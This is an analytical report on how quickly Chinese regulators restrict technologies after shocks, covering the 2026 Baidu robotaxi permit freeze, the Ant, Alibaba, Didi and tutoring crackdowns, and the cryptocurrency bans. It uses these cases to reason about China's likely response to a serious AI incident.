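# How fast Chinese authorities restrict technologies after shocks, and what that suggests for a serious AI incident

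## What counts as a shock, and how Chinese authorities restrict a technology

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 self-driving taxis stopped in live traffic in Wuhan after a reported system failure at their operator, the Chinese company Baidu, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. By 29 April, national authorities had stopped issuing new permits for such vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star.

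Chinese authorities have moved this quickly against several other technologies and industries, but in other cases they have taken years. The question is how fast they restrict a technology after an event that alarms them, and what that record suggests about their response to a serious AI incident. Here, a serious AI incident is one in which an AI system kills or injures many people, disrupts essential services or escapes its operator's control. Answering the question requires care with dates, because "China cracked down within days" can mean at least three different things.

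### Shocks and the four dates

A shock is an event that officials treat as requiring action, such as an accident, a scandal, a product that appears suddenly, or an open challenge to policy. Because this definition depends on how officials react rather than how much harm the event did, it excludes accidents that officials dismissed. Any speed measured from shocks therefore shows only how fast authorities act once officials see a need for action.

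Four dates describe each episode. The *first act* is the first official step that changes what a company may do, such as an order to stop signing up new users, but not a minister's speech expressing worry. The *binding rule* is the final published rule or notice with legal force. A draft for public comment is dated separately because it binds nobody, even if firms start adjusting to it. *Full effect* comes when the restriction applies to everyone it covers, including firms that had a grace period. *Lifting* is when the authorities withdraw the restriction, relax it or let it lapse. This date is often the hardest to establish, because an unannounced restriction can also end without an announcement. For the Wuhan freeze, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that permits were available again, while AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China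 resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reported that permits were being issued again only in some cities.

An invented case shows how much the response time depends on which step is counted. On 1 March a delivery robot catches fire in a block of flats and kills two people. On 3 March the market regulator calls in the manufacturer's managers and tells them to halt sales. Ministries publish a draft rule on 15 May and the final rule on 1 September, which gives owners of robots already in use until the following 1 March to replace the batteries. The government took 2 days to act, 184 days to issue a binding rule, and a year to bring that rule fully into effect. Someone who wanted to praise the system's speed or condemn it as arbitrary would quote the 2 days, but residents of the block would care more about the full year, because owners can keep using the old batteries until then.

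### Who acts

The Communist Party sets the direction and the government carries it out, in law as well as in practice. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places all lawmaking under Party leadership. Senior leaders sit on Party commissions that coordinate policy across ministries. The Party's cyberspace commission matters most for AI, because its office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services. The State Council, China's cabinet under the premier, ranks below the Party leadership.

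Several agencies regulate AI in China, each with its own responsibilities. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes the CAC as their coordinator. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates industry, including self-driving vehicles. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles fraud, deepfakes and other criminal uses. Two other bodies are relevant to the earlier episodes. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, has authority over cryptocurrency through its control of money and payments, and the National Press and Publication Administration approves video games. Local governments do much of the daily supervision.

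How quickly authorities restrict a technology depends partly on which agency is responsible for the problem. An agency acting alone under its own powers can move as soon as its leaders decide. If the problem falls under two agencies, someone has to get them to agree first.

### From a phone call to a statute

The lightest instrument is window guidance, meaning unpublished instructions from officials to firms or lower offices. An official can use it the same day because it needs no draft, consultation or signature from another ministry. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in early 2025, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet its leadership and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Nobody published an order in that case, and the speed of window guidance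 is generally hard to measure because outsiders learn of it from leaks, which may come weeks late.

In a summons (*yuetan*), regulators call a company's managers to a meeting and tell them what to change. An agency can decide to do this on its own and hold the meeting within a day or two. A summons creates no new rule, but it works because the managers know what further action the same agency could take.

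Removal from app stores is nearly as quick. The regulator tells the few companies that run the stores to take an app down, citing a breach of an existing law. New users can no longer download the app, though copies already on phones may keep working.

These steps carry little legal weight, but they can do enormous damage to a company. On 24 December 2020 the market regulator announced in a single sentence online that it was investigating Alibaba, the e-commerce group, for antitrust violations. In *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix 2024), Angela Zhang, a law professor who has written a book on Chinese technology regulation, says the shares promptly fell more than 13 percent, wiping out over $100 billion in value. The shares rose when the regulator fined Alibaba four months later.

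Officials can freeze approvals wherever a company already needs a permit, and they need no new power to do so. The agency that controls the permits decides, although ministries may have to get local governments to cooperate, as MIIT and two other agencies did in April 2026 when they called in officials from the cities with robotaxi pilots. The weakness of a freeze is that it mostly restricts new companies and expansion by existing ones. According to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, the Wuhan freeze kept companies from adding cars, starting pilots or entering new cities, a narrower restriction than taking existing fleets off the road. Officials also can't freeze approvals for a technology that doesn't need them, but public AI services often do. Many providers of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other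 content, must file with the authorities before launch, which gives officials a way to block new services.

A campaign is a fixed period of intensive enforcement of existing rules against a named problem, usually run by several agencies. The agencies have to agree on targets and local offices have to find staff, so a campaign more realistically takes weeks than days to organize. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, aimed at services that had, among other things, skipped mandatory filing, failed to label AI-generated material or spread false information.

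A joint notice is published and binds everyone it addresses. Chinese administrative law ranks such notices below formal rules, and a 2018 circular from the General Office of the State Council, *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知*, limits what they can do. Agencies may not use a notice to create a licence, a penalty or a coercive measure, or to add to anyone's duties unlawfully. A State Council guideline from the same year also requires officials to review a notice's legal validity before it takes effect, according to China Daily's *Validity to be reviewed before regulations take effect* (2018). When the signing agencies already agree, the process can probably be completed in days or a few weeks. But a ministry can act quickly by notice only if an existing law gives it a legal basis. This is rarely much of an obstacle in a field that already has broad prohibitions, though it could be in a new field.

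Interim measures are binding rules that ministries issue without going through the legislature. "Interim" describes the title more than the legal weight, since the ordinary procedure for ministry rules applies. That procedure is in the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), a decision that revised the rules on rulemaking, and it has several points at which a draft can stall:

- The ministry puts the project on its annual plan, or justifies adding it later.
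- The drafters consult every other ministry whose duties the rule touches. If the subject falls within the powers of two or more departments, they must issue the rule jointly, and a rule that one of them issues alone is void.
- The drafters publish the text for comment, generally for at least 30 days, unless the law requires secrecy.
- The ministry's legal office reviews the draft, and may shelve it or send it back if other departments dispute its main provisions and the drafters have not properly consulted them.
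- A ministerial meeting decides, the minister signs, and the rule takes effect 30 days after publication. It can take effect at once if it concerns national security, exchange rates or monetary policy, or if delay would hinder its implementation.

The month for public comment and the month before a rule takes effect add up to two months, not counting drafting and debate, and regulators can move faster only by using the waivers. The CAC's rules on generative AI took about three months from draft (April 2023) to final text (July 2023). Seven agencies signed them, and the Carnegie Endowment's researchers read the order of the signatures as a ranking of bureaucratic influence. They also describe a newer hurdle, an assessment of how proposed rules are likely to affect the economy, especially business confidence. Even so, Legal 500 says these narrow ministry measures let regulators respond faster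 than one comprehensive statute would, which seems right.

A State Council regulation ranks above a ministry rule and needs more agreement. The State Council's *行政法规制定程序条例* (2001) sets out the procedure. Departments propose projects for an annual plan, which the Party centre and the State Council both approve. Drafts that make major changes to economic or social policy also go to the Party centre. If a draft touches staffing, finance or tax, the drafters need the consent of the departments in charge. A State Council meeting then considers the draft, or the State Council approves it directly if it is simple and uncontested, and the premier signs it.

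This process is probably slow in most cases. But the State Council may decide not to publish a draft for comment, whereas a ministry needs a legal ground for secrecy to withhold one. The State Council can also issue a decision or order that gives ministries the legal basis to impose new duties. Nothing in the written procedure seems to prevent the premier's office from acting within a week if it wanted to.

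Laws come last. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, generally votes on a bill after three readings, each at a separate meeting. It ordinarily meets about every two months, so three readings usually take at least four months. The published draft is open for comment for at least 30 days, unless the committee's leaders decide otherwise. Two readings are enough where there is broad consensus. Since a 2023 amendment, one reading can be enough in an "emergency situation", even without consensus or a narrow subject. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the amendment, warns that using this power would rule out public participation. The committee can also pass short statutes called "decisions" after a single review, according to NPC Observer. Only a law can create crimes and punishments or take away personal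 freedom, so a ministry that wants offenders imprisoned has to rely on existing criminal law or wait for the legislature.

In a real episode the authorities usually climb several of these steps, and the first act and the binding rule come from different ones.

### Famous cases and drawers full of drafts

The episodes people cite as proof of Chinese speed are the fast ones, and slow decisions rarely make headlines. An average response time based only on well-known cases would therefore almost inevitably be short, and it would not measure how often a shock leads to no restriction at all.

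Chinese authorities sometimes move slowly. The legislature put a general AI law on its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but officials have still published no draft, according to Legal 500. A shock can even slow lawmaking down. In April 2015 the Standing Committee first reviewed a revision of the Securities Law that would have changed how companies list their shares. The stock market crashed two months later, and lawmakers put the revision on hold. They took it up again in 2017, despite major disagreements, because of a rule on bills that had sat idle for two years. Shelving a plan to loosen controls was arguably the cautious response, but it still delayed new legislation.

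Zhang's account suggests why the sample splits into fast and slow cases. She told Hendrix that regulators do very little while signals from the top are unclear, then too much once the leadership has made its wishes plain. If she is right, few real episodes would be close to the average speed, and knowing whether the leadership has sent a signal would be more useful than knowing that average.

The other difficulty is that a shock may only trigger a measure already in preparation. Popular accounts date the Chinese campaign against its technology companies from a speech in October 2020 by Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, who criticised financial regulators shortly before his payments company Ant was due to go public. According to Zhang, the regulators were already on high alert. Ant was presenting itself as a technology firm, which spared it financial licences and earned it a much higher valuation,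 and the regulators feared a bubble. The speech mattered, but counting days from it leaves out the time during which their concern had been building. Generative AI is a milder example. The CAC could draft its 2023 rules within months partly because it reused a registry of algorithms it had built under its 2022 rules on recommendation systems.

Rulemaking plans and comment periods can help show whether a rule was a response to a shock. Ministries must publish annual rulemaking plans that list each rule's name, drafting office and expected completion date. A rule that appears on a plan from before the shock was not a response to it, even if the ministry presents it as one. If a ministry publishes a binding rule less than 30 days after a shock, it cannot have started and finished an ordinary comment period since the shock. The drafters must have started consulting the public beforehand, shortened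 the consultation or skipped it.

Cases where officials had already drafted rules before the shock still belong in the record, because officials facing an AI incident would also have drafts for at least some kinds of harm. Binding rules on false or unlabelled content are already in force. For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, Legal 500 finds no dedicated binding rules, only a policy document from May 2026. The time officials took to finish a half-written rule is therefore a fair guide to how fast they would respond to an incident involving false or unlabelled content, but a poor one for an incident involving agents.

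## The platform crackdown of 2020–21

Between November 2020 and July 2021, Chinese authorities stopped the largest share offering ever attempted, fined Alibaba a record sum, barred the ride-hailing company Didi from signing up new users and ordered tutoring companies to stop making a profit. Most of these measures hit platform companies, the large internet firms that run marketplaces, payment services and apps. Some of the first acts came overnight, but the later steps took months or years. People who argue that Beijing can act overnight usually have this period in mind.

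### Ant Group

Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, was close to listing when Jack Ma gave his speech. It had set its share price the evening before, on 23 October 2020, and trading was due to start in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November. The South China Morning Post's *Ant Group affirms pledge to embrace supervision, stable innovation in regulatory meeting* (2020) put the sale at up to $39.67 billion.

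Ma spoke on 24 October at a finance conference in Shanghai, and the blog Interconnected published a full translation. He compared the Basel Accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold, to a club for old people. He argued that China's risk came from having no proper financial system at all. He accused Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality because they lent against collateral, and he wanted them to judge borrowers by data instead, as Ant did. He said "we cannot use yesterday's way to manage the future" and argued that regulators were good at intervening but bad at watching a young business develop.

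On 2 November, nine days later, four financial regulators led by the central bank summoned Ma, along with Ant's chairman and chief executive. They warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and leverage as a bank, according to Fortune (2020). At about the same time, the banking regulator and the central bank published draft rules on online micro-lending for consultation, according to *Financial Policy Information Weekly* (2020), a digest from the state news agency Xinhua.

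The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, day ten. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the summons and a change in the regulatory environment for financial technology, and concluded that Ant might no longer meet the listing conditions. Ant halted the Hong Kong listing less than an hour later, as CGTN's *Ant Group's IPO in Shanghai and Hong Kong halted* (2020) reported. On 5 November Ant and its underwriters called off the Shanghai offering and arranged refunds, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021).

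The authorities needed no new binding rule for any of this. The micro-lending rules were only a draft for comment, although the trade outlet IBS Intelligence reported that financial technology regulation had changed the day before the suspension. The exchange relied on existing listing rules and treated the prospect of stricter regulation as a reason Ant might no longer qualify.

The suspension took full effect at once, but Ant went on lending and processing payments. Regulators worried mostly about Ant's highly leveraged online loans and the threat they posed to financial stability, according to Caixin's *Top Financial Watchdogs to Lecture Ant Group on Regulation, Consumer Rights* (2020). On 26 December, 63 days after the speech, the same four agencies called Ant in again. The central bank's deputy governor, Pan Gongsheng, then listed five demands, published as *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng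 Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*. Ant was to return to its origins in payments, run its credit-reporting business only under a licence, set up a financial holding company with adequate capital, correct its lending, insurance and wealth products, and bring its securities business into compliance. Pan set no deadline and asked Ant to draw up its own timetable. The authorities had stopped a transaction that needed an exchange's consent within ten days of the speech, but after two months they were still telling Ant how to change the lending business that worried them most.

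### Alibaba

On 4 November 2020, the day after the Ant halt, the market regulator opened a case against an Alibaba subsidiary for failing to report its purchase of the department-store company Intime. According to the regulator's penalty decision, the share purchases began in March 2014. The regulator found that the deal had not restricted competition. By November 2020, only the political climate around Alibaba had changed.

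The larger case came on 24 December, 61 days after the speech, when the regulator announced an antitrust investigation of Alibaba itself. The law firm CMS notes that the regulator acted on tip-offs. The central bank announced the second meeting with Ant on the same day, in *Financial Regulators to Have a Regulatory Talk with Ant Group* (2020). It seems unlikely that the two agencies chose the date separately.

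The regulator sent Alibaba its statement of objections, the formal list of charges, on 6 April 2021 and announced the fine four days later. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* attributes the short gap to Alibaba having waived its right to comment, mount a defence or ask for a hearing. The fine was 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of the company's 2019 sales in China, according to the translated decision in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*. It exceeded the previous Chinese record, imposed on the American chipmaker Qualcomm in 2015, as Ye and Zhang reported in *Alibaba antitrust investigation*. The regulator also gave Alibaba 15 days to report on how it was correcting the violation and told it to overhaul its compliance.

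An investigation alarms investors but does not change what a company may do. The first act to restrict Alibaba was therefore arguably the April decision, 168 days after the speech and 107 days after the regulator announced the investigation. That is still quick for a major antitrust case, partly because Alibaba chose not to contest it.

### Didi

Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. On 2 July, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. DigiChina's *CAC Announces 'Cybersecurity Review' of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) translates the two-sentence notice. On 4 July, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, citing illegal collection of personal data (Caixin, *China's Cybersecurity Regulator Orders Didi Removed From App Stores*, 2021). On 5 July, it opened reviews of three apps belonging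 to two other companies that had recently listed in the United States. On 9 July, nine days after the listing, it ordered stores to remove 25 more Didi apps (Chan, *Didi warns of 'adverse impact' after 25 apps are removed*, 2021).

The CAC had no legal power to block a foreign listing, as Chandler, McGregor and Barrett (2021) point out in *How Didi's data debacle doomed China's love affair with Wall Street*. It instead used the review procedure, in force since June 2020, which regulators had written to address the risk that operators of critical infrastructure would buy unsafe network equipment and services. The CAC had never publicly announced such a review before, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2021). The rules allowed 45 working days for an ordinary review, with a possible extension of 15, and another 45 or more if the agencies disagreed. The CAC took 384 calendar days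 to announce the outcome.

Didi's listing counts as a shock because officials saw it as defiance. Euronews (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the CAC had suggested weeks beforehand that Didi delay the listing and check its network security. Officials feared that the disclosure required for a US listing might put Didi's data in foreign hands. Didi said it had received no explicit warning. A year later the CAC accused the company of refusing to meet regulators' clear requirements and only pretending to comply. It did not say whether these requirements included postponing the listing, and it kept its national security findings secret.

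The CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, on 21 July 2022, and fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. Webster (2022), in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses*, translates the official explanation. The CAC counted 16 violations and 64.7 billion items of illegally handled personal information, including 107 million pieces of facial recognition data. It based the penalty on three data laws. Two of them took effect in September and November 2021, after Didi's listing, but the CAC said Didi's practices had continued past those dates.

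A general rule took longer than the action against Didi. Within a week of the listing, the State Council promised new rules on overseas listings and stricter control of data leaving the country. On 4 January 2022, the CAC and twelve other agencies published revised Cybersecurity Review Measures, effective 15 February, which required platforms holding personal data on more than a million users to pass a review before listing abroad. The binding rule came 188 days after the shock and took full effect after 230.

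Didi lost market share during the freeze but kept operating. Existing passengers and drivers could use the service as before, according to the company's statement in Yuan (2021), *Didi Suspended from App Stores in China Over Data Protection*. Didi's market share fell from 90 percent before the clampdown to 70 percent between March and August 2022 (Caixin, *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users*, 2023). In December 2022 it still handled an estimated 368 million rides, compared with 54 million for its rival T3 and 12 million for Meituan (South China Morning Post, *Didi's relaunch of user sign-ups bodes well for its ride-hailing business*). The CAC could block new registrations and downloads for a public chatbot in the same way, but Didi's experience suggests that most existing users would keep using it.

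### The tutoring ban

On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued rules that ended for-profit tutoring in school subjects for primary and junior middle school students. The industry was worth about $100 billion, and its three largest companies employed more than 170,000 people, according to Reuters. The *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021) barred local authorities from approving new companies of this kind and required existing ones to register as non-profit institutions. The companies could not raise money on the stock market or take foreign capital. They could not teach on weekends, on public holidays or during school vacations, and online lessons could last no more than 30 minutes and had to end by 9 p.m.

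It is hard to identify a shock behind the tutoring ban. In published answers to journalists, an Education Ministry official attributed it to long-standing problems: heavy homework, high fees, an influx of investors' money, and tutoring companies that collapsed or absconded with prepaid fees. *轻装前行，“双减”护航* (2021), a briefing the law firm Han Kun published months before the ban, traces the policy to a State Council opinion of 2012 and a campaign against tutoring companies in 2018. On 7 January 2021 the education minister called for a vigorous clean-up of the industry. Drafters then visited several cities and analysed data on 18,600 tutoring companies, 680,000 pupils and 740,000 parents. On 21 May a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved the text, and the authorities published it 64 days later.

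The ban came 198 days after the minister's speech and nearly nine years after the 2012 opinion, though it surprised investors. This preparation probably also explains why one document could be so sweeping.

Enforcement was fast for an industry of that size. By 21 December, 150 days after publication, more than 80 percent of companies had closed, according to ministry data in the state-run Global Times. By the end of February 2022, offline companies had fallen from 124,000 to 9,728 and online companies from 263 to 34, according to Global Times' *Private educational institutions in China are slashed by about 90 percent*. All the remaining companies had become non-profits. These figures come from the ministry responsible for the reductions, and they count only registered businesses, not tutors who went underground. Industry insiders told Feng of the South China Morning Post that the ban had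 not really lightened the load on pupils and parents, because competition for good schooling was as fierce as before.

The 2021 document was a policy opinion from the Party and the cabinet, not a law or a State Council regulation. The Education Ministry did not publish a draft regulation on licensing, schedules, prices and penalties until 8 February 2024, according to China Briefing's *China's New Draft Regulations for After-School Tutoring* (2024). That was 929 days after the ban.

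| Case | Day 0 | First act | Binding rule | Full effect | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Speech, 24 October 2020 | Day 10: listing halted | None needed; draft lending rules at about day 9 | Day 10 | None: Ant called off the offering on day 12 |
| Alibaba | The same speech | Day 168: fine and orders (investigation announced on day 61) | None needed; existing antitrust law | Day 168 | No ban to lift |
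| Didi | Listing, 30 June 2021 | Day 2: no new users | Day 188: review rules for all large platforms | Day 9 for Didi's apps; day 230 for the general rule | Day 565: new users allowed |
| Tutoring | Party approval, 21 May 2021, as there was no clear shock | Day 64: ban published | Day 64, as a Party and cabinet document | About day 283: all survivors non-profit | No formal date; quiet easing reported in 2024 |

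### Did the speech cause it?

The ten days between Ma's speech and the halt show how long the Chinese state takes to respond to a provocation with restrictions only if the speech was the whole reason for the halt. The authorities may have been about to act anyway, in which case the interval is very weak evidence of their response time.

Work on several of the measures had begun before Ma spoke. China started revising its antitrust law at the start of 2020, for the first time since the law took effect in 2008 (CGTN, 2021), and issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021. Officials had probably also been working on the draft lending rules for some time, because two agencies published them about nine days after the speech, and agencies normally have to consult each other before publishing a draft. This is consistent with Zhang's account, in which regulators were already worried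 about Ant.

Party statements on capital are only limited evidence that regulators prepared the crackdown in advance. Pan justified the December talks with Ant by citing a Politburo meeting and the Central Economic Work Conference, where leaders had called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly" expansion of capital. Both meetings took place in December 2020, after the exchange halted Ant's listing in November and shortly before regulators announced the Alibaba investigation. They can help explain the timing of the Alibaba investigation, but not the decision to halt Ant's listing.

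The halt may also have had a cause unrelated to the speech. In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that a central government investigation had found that well-connected people stood to profit through investment vehicles that owned stakes in Ant. They included associates of Ma and, through the buyout firm Boyu Capital, a grandson of the former president Jiang Zemin, according to Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO*. The investigation took place weeks before the planned listing, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The speech came only 12 days before it, so the investigation could well have started first.

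However, the way the halt happened makes it unlikely that the authorities had decided on it before the speech on 24 October. They let Ant set its price on 23 October. They then let 1.55 million people in Hong Kong apply for shares, in an order book that stayed open until 30 October, while retail investors in Shanghai bid 19.05 trillion yuan, 870 times the supply. Officials who had already decided to stop the sale would have had good reason to do so before taking the public's money. They seem to have changed their minds in the ten days after the speech. The speech is the most obvious explanation, though the findings about Ant's shareholders could have reached the leadership in the same days.

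The Wall Street Journal reported on 12 November 2020 that Xi personally decided to stop Ant's listing, citing Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter. Reuters (2020) relayed the report but got no immediate comment from Ant and could not reach the State Council's information office. Na, in *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun*, adds that it was unclear whether Xi or someone else first proposed the halt. All of these accounts rely on the Journal's anonymous sources, and no official document mentions Xi's role.

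The report is still credible, because four financial regulators and a stock exchange acted against the country's most famous businessman within two days of each other, and agencies rarely act together that fast without instructions from above.

The speech seems to have set the date of the halt but not the direction of policy. Regulators already wanted bank-like limits on Ant's lending before Ma spoke, and without the speech they would probably have imposed them more slowly and after the listing. The merger case against Alibaba's subsidiary supports this. The regulator had ignored the subsidiary's purchase of Intime for years and took it up the day after the halt, which suggests that officials saw the halt as permission to act.

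The speech explains much less about what followed. Didi had its own trigger eight months later, and the tutoring policy was older than Ant's plan to list. Didi is the clearest case of a shock followed by a response, but the CAC had reportedly already been worried about the company's data for weeks. In both fast cases, officials already had a grievance and a legal power they could stretch to cover it. They could well take longer to respond to an accident involving a technology that no agency had been watching.

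### The relaxation of 2022–23

By mid-2022 a slowing economy gave officials a reason to stop. China Policy's *Didi fined C¥8 bn for data security breaches* reported that many experts saw the CAC's fine that July as a sign that the data security crackdown was nearly over. It linked the change to the slowdown and a wish for more predictable regulation. On 16 January 2023 Didi announced that it could sign up new users again, 563 days after the CAC had stopped it. Reuters' *China lifts ban on ride-hailing giant Didi's new user registration* (2023) reported that policymakers wanted to restore private businesses' confidence and were counting on technology companies to help revive an economy hurt by the pandemic. In July 2023 the authorities fined Ant about 7 billion yuan and said they had dealt with most of the problems in the platforms' financial businesses.

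Didi said the registration ban ended because it had cooperated with the review and carried out a "comprehensive rectification". That may be part of the reason, though outsiders can't check it. Didi had already left the New York exchange in June 2022, which undid the original offence, and received its penalty in July. The ban still continued for another 179 days after the penalty. The timing of its end fits the government's worry about growth at least as well as it fits changes inside the company.

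After the easing, the authorities kept the powers they had used. The revised review rules stayed in force, and Tom Nunlist, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, told the South China Morning Post in January 2023 that Beijing "will not leave tech alone".

Tutoring companies waited much longer for relief, although the ban had cost tens of thousands of jobs and the economic case for easing applied to them too. This may be because Didi's ban concerned one company, and officials could end it by declaring the company reformed. Xi had chaired the meeting that approved the tutoring policy, and the policy promised to reduce parents' costs and anxiety, so a public reversal would have meant admitting failure. In August 2024 the government issued a directive that some observers read as a softening, according to the Qatar Tribune. That October, *China's private tutoring firms emerge from the shadows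 after crackdown* (Hall and Chen, 2024) reported that officials were easing pressure on the companies to help the economy, without formally acknowledging it.

In these two cases, the severe restrictions lasted about a year and a half when they targeted one company and at least three years when they covered an industry. Two cases are a weak basis for a rule, and the figure for tutoring is uncertain because nobody announced an end to the restrictions. Tutoring also continued throughout, as companies redesigned their courses to get around the restrictions. One mother in southern China told Reuters she was paying about 3,000 yuan a month for her two children's lessons. In September 2024 New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, was still warning investors of "significant risks" from how officials interpret and apply the rules.

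## Cryptocurrency bans and gaming limits for minors, tightened in steps

Chinese authorities restricted cryptocurrency in 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2026, and they limited children's time on online games in 2007, 2019 and 2021. These repeated restrictions help test whether the government moves faster with practice. It did move faster on games. On cryptocurrency, officials didn't get consistently quicker at writing each new notice, but they gave companies less time to comply.

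### Bitcoin and the banks, 2013–14

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no government or company issues, and people mostly trade it on online exchanges. In 2013 it went from obscure to wildly popular in China. State television showed a half-hour documentary about it in May, according to *Bitcoin's Uncertain Future in China* (Gloudeman, 2014), a brief for a US congressional commission. In October the exchange BTC China overtook Japan's Mt. Gox as the world's busiest. Favourable reports on state television and in the People's Daily in November set off a rush to buy, according to *Bitcoin could Beijing make or break it* (Dorsey, 2013), a law firm's series on the subject. The price reached nearly $1,200 that month, more than 50 times its level a year earlier.

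Within a week of the peak, the central bank, MIIT and the banking, securities and insurance regulators signed a joint notice. It is dated 3 December, although many accounts use 5 December, when the central bank published it. Central Banking's *China moves to block Bitcoin as digital currency gains credence* explains that the agencies issued the notice to financial institutions on the Tuesday and told the public later that week.

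The notice barred banks and payment companies from pricing anything in bitcoin, trading it, insuring it or settling payments for it, with no transition period. Ordinary people could still trade at their own risk, and exchanges only had to register with the telecoms regulator. The agencies said they wanted to protect the public's property and the yuan's status, prevent money laundering and keep the financial system stable, according to Xinhua's *China warns against use of Bitcoin* (2013). Fraud may have played a part too. The same week, police announced that they had detained three operators of a trading platform in Zhejiang whose users may have lost 25 million yuan (Associated Press, 2013). But that platform had shut down in October, so the price surge looks like the more immediate trigger.

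Exchanges soon found ways around the notice. On 16 December the central bank told the largest payment companies to stop handling digital currency by 31 January, giving them 46 days. Two days later BTC China stopped taking deposits in yuan, and the price in China fell to less than half its peak. Exchanges then began taking customers' money directly into their corporate bank accounts. In late March 2014 the magazine Caixin reported that the central bank had ordered banks to close those accounts by 15 April. The three biggest exchanges said they had received no such order, and some heard about it only from their local bank branches. On 11 April the central bank's governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, said publicly that banning bitcoin was out of the question and compared bitcoin to stamp collecting.

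This window guidance was confusing and worked only briefly. Gloudeman found that the yuan's share of bitcoin trading returned to its earlier level within weeks of the April deadline. By 2017, yuan trades made up more than 90 percent of the world total, according to the Law Library of Congress' *Regulation of Cryptocurrency*.

### Coin offerings and the exchanges, 2017

Initial coin offerings, the next target, barely existed in 2013. In these offerings, a start-up sells newly created digital tokens to the public, usually for bitcoin or another cryptocurrency. Buyers had at most an unaudited white paper to go on. *Regulation of ICO in China* (Xun, Ke and Wei, 2017), a Tsinghua University report, cites official figures of five Chinese projects in total before 2017 and 27 in June 2017 alone. In the first half of that year, Chinese offerings raised 2.6 billion yuan from more than 100,000 people.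 One project, PressOne, raised nearly 500 million yuan in four hours without a white paper. People close to the regulators said that 90 percent of the projects were suspected frauds, though this seems to be a case for a ban rather than a measured rate.

The official response began on 5 July, when a state technical committee on internet finance warned that offerings typically drew more than 200 people each, enough to count as illegal fundraising. On 18 August the central bank met the banking and securities regulators to discuss how the law should classify the offerings. A draft State Council regulation on illegal fundraising, published on 24 August, covered money raised by issuing virtual currency. On 2 September the office in charge of cleaning up internet finance instructed local governments to act.

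Two days later, on 4 September, the five agencies from 2013, the CAC and the regulator that registered companies announced the ban. Mok (2017), in *Announcement on Guarding Against the Risks of Coin Offerings and Financing*, summarises the central article as requiring all coin offerings to stop that day.

The ban came 61 days after the July warning but only 17 days after the August meeting. The delay apparently came from working out how the law classified coin offerings. Once officials decided they were unauthorised public fundraising, which was already illegal, they could ban them without a new statute. The two extra agencies also enabled officials to shut down a platform's website, have its app removed from stores or suspend its business licence. The 2013 notice had threatened none of these penalties for ordinary trading.

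The announcement barred exchanges from converting between yuan and cryptocurrency but set no closing date. Local officials obtained closing dates by summoning the exchanges. On 14 September BTC China said it would stop all trading on 30 September. The next day Beijing officials summoned the exchanges registered in the city, told them to stop registering new users immediately, and gave them until midnight to announce when they would stop trading. Two of the biggest, Huobi and OKCoin, chose to end yuan trading by 31 October, 57 days after the announcement. Other exchanges closed within a week or two, according to Xun and colleagues' list of closing dates.

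### Mining and trading, 2021

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by using computers to race to solve mathematical puzzles that confirm transactions. This takes a lot of electricity, so miners went where power was cheap. In January 2018 the internet finance office asked local governments to withdraw miners' discounts on electricity, tax and land and to guide them out of the business in an orderly way. Progress was slow, since some of those governments had offered the discounts to attract jobs and investment. In April 2021 China still hosted nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining.

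Another speculative boom in early 2021 drew the leadership's attention back to cryptocurrency trading and mining. On 21 May the State Council's financial stability committee promised to crack down on both, the cabinet's first such pledge on mining according to Fortune (2021). Inner Mongolia had already opened a channel for tips about illegal mines on 18 May, China Banking News reported.

The provinces acted within weeks of the pledge. On 9 June a prefecture in Xinjiang told officials at a large industrial park to shut down its mines by 2 p.m. that day, and Qinghai province also ordered closures, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021). Sichuan ordered 26 mining projects to close by 20 June, and utilities cut power to mines across the province at midnight. Many Sichuan mines ran on hydropower, so carbon emissions can't have been the only concern.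 Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) reported that Beijing mainly wanted to eliminate financial risk from speculation, and that the environment was a further reason.

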